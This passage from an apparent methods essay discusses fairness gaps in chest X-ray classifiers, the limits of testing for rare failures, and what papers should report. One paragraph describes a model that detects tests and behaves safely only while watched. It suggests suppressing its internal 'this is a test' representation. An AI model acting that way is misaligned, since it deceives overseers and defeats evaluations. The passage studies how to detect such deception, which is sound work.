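The models encode sex most strongly of the three, but removing it made almost no difference. Heart failure mattered more because it often occurs with the findings the classifiers detected. Removing race did not make the classifiers fairer. The gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUC went from 0.071 to 0.070.

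This result is compatible with the *Nature Medicine* study because the two measured different things. A model can rank ill patients above healthy ones equally well in two groups and still miss more illness in one, because a single cut-off may suit one group's scores better than the other's. Kim and colleagues found larger gaps in error rates at a fixed cut-off than in AUC. Their removal was also incomplete, since a more flexible classifier could still predict sex and race from the altered activations, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. They also did not retrain the image models themselves, which the earlier study did and hospitals' suppliers commonly do.

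Their race gap of about 0.07 may also exaggerate the problem, because it is the difference between the best and worst of four groups. Chance alone would make that difference greater than zero, especially when some groups are small. Averaged over all findings and models, the four groups' AUCs ranged from 0.752 to 0.767.

Scoring a model against the facts is also difficult here. In Kim and colleagues' data, the "right" answers come from a program that reads radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in one group, a model that does the same will be scored as correct. Later scans, biopsies or patient outcomes would be better evidence.

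Reducing the demographic information in a model would not always improve it either. Yang and colleagues note in the *Nature Medicine* study that sex directly causes some differences in disease, as in breast cancer, and a model should use it in those cases. They also warn that a fairness gap can shrink because a model gets worse for the group it served better. If a model misses 30% of illness in one group and 10% in another, missing 30% in both closes the gap without helping either group. The last step of the procedure therefore has to measure the harm to each group as well as the difference between them.

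The unequal error rates are harmful enough to act on, although researchers haven't settled how much of the inequality comes from the models' use of demographic information and how much from differences in disease, in the images or in the labels. A hospital can act now by measuring missed diagnoses for each group among its own patients. A developer choosing between equally accurate models without data from that hospital has some reason to prefer the one that encodes less demographic information.

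### What the procedure cannot settle

Every step can miss rare failures. If a harmful answer has probability p on each use, the probability of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. So if the mushroom app makes no dangerous mistakes on 3,000 photographs, the team can be 95% confident only that the rate of such mistakes is below about 1 in 1,000. At that limit, the app would still make about 100 of them in 100,000 photographs.

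Testing disputed photographs makes better use of the team's time. If they make up 2% of what users send, 3,000 tests on them without a mistake put their part of the risk at no more than about 2 mistakes in 100,000 uses. But these tests give no information about the other 98%, which is where any mistakes shared by people and the app would be. For the most severe harms, even a well-chosen test set may be far too small, and the team needs safeguards that work when the model fails, such as an expert who examines the mushroom itself.

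Test results can also stop being valid when the conditions of use change. In one example from the *Nature Medicine* study, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women. Thorough testing at Stanford would have given no warning of this. The researchers therefore recommend continuous monitoring in every hospital that uses such a model, and note that the FDA does not require developers to validate clinical AI on outside data.

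The hardest problem is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Most of the steps rely on watching what the model does, and such a model could give safe answers that overseers predict correctly on every disputed input and still cause harm in use. Barez and colleagues warn that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to this kind of deception. Internal tools help somewhat, since they have already revealed a model treating a situation as a test without saying so. A developer could look for the representation of "this is a test", suppress it and repeat the disputed inputs. If the answers got worse, that would be strong evidence of a problem. If they stayed the same, the developer might have missed part of the representation, because of the same redundancy that complicates other interventions.

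### What a paper should report

*The Dead Salmons* asks researchers to state their baselines, their uncertainty, the scope of their claim and the alternatives they have not ruled out. Applied to a distance from human concepts, this suggests a minimum. Before calling such a distance a safety risk, a paper should report:

1. The harm it predicts, the people who would suffer it and the use in which it would occur.
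2. The human reference, the test items, the layer and the formula behind the score.
3. The same score for networks with random weights and for one person compared with another, with a margin of error for each.
4. The items that contribute most to the gap, and why they matter in that use.
5. What happened to the model's answers when the researchers altered the part that differs, compared with a random change of the same size.
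6. How often disputed inputs occur in real use, and how often the model and people are each wrong about them according to an independent record.
7. Whether the people who supervise the model can predict its errors.

A matched experiment that closes the gap would make the case much stronger, but it is too expensive to require of every paper, and outsiders cannot retrain a closed model. Most research groups with access to a model's activations can provide the other items, except perhaps data on real use, which developers often keep private. A group without that data can estimate the harm under a range of assumptions about how common disputed inputs are. A paper that stops after the third item has measured a difference between a model and some people, and should describe its result that way in the title and abstract.
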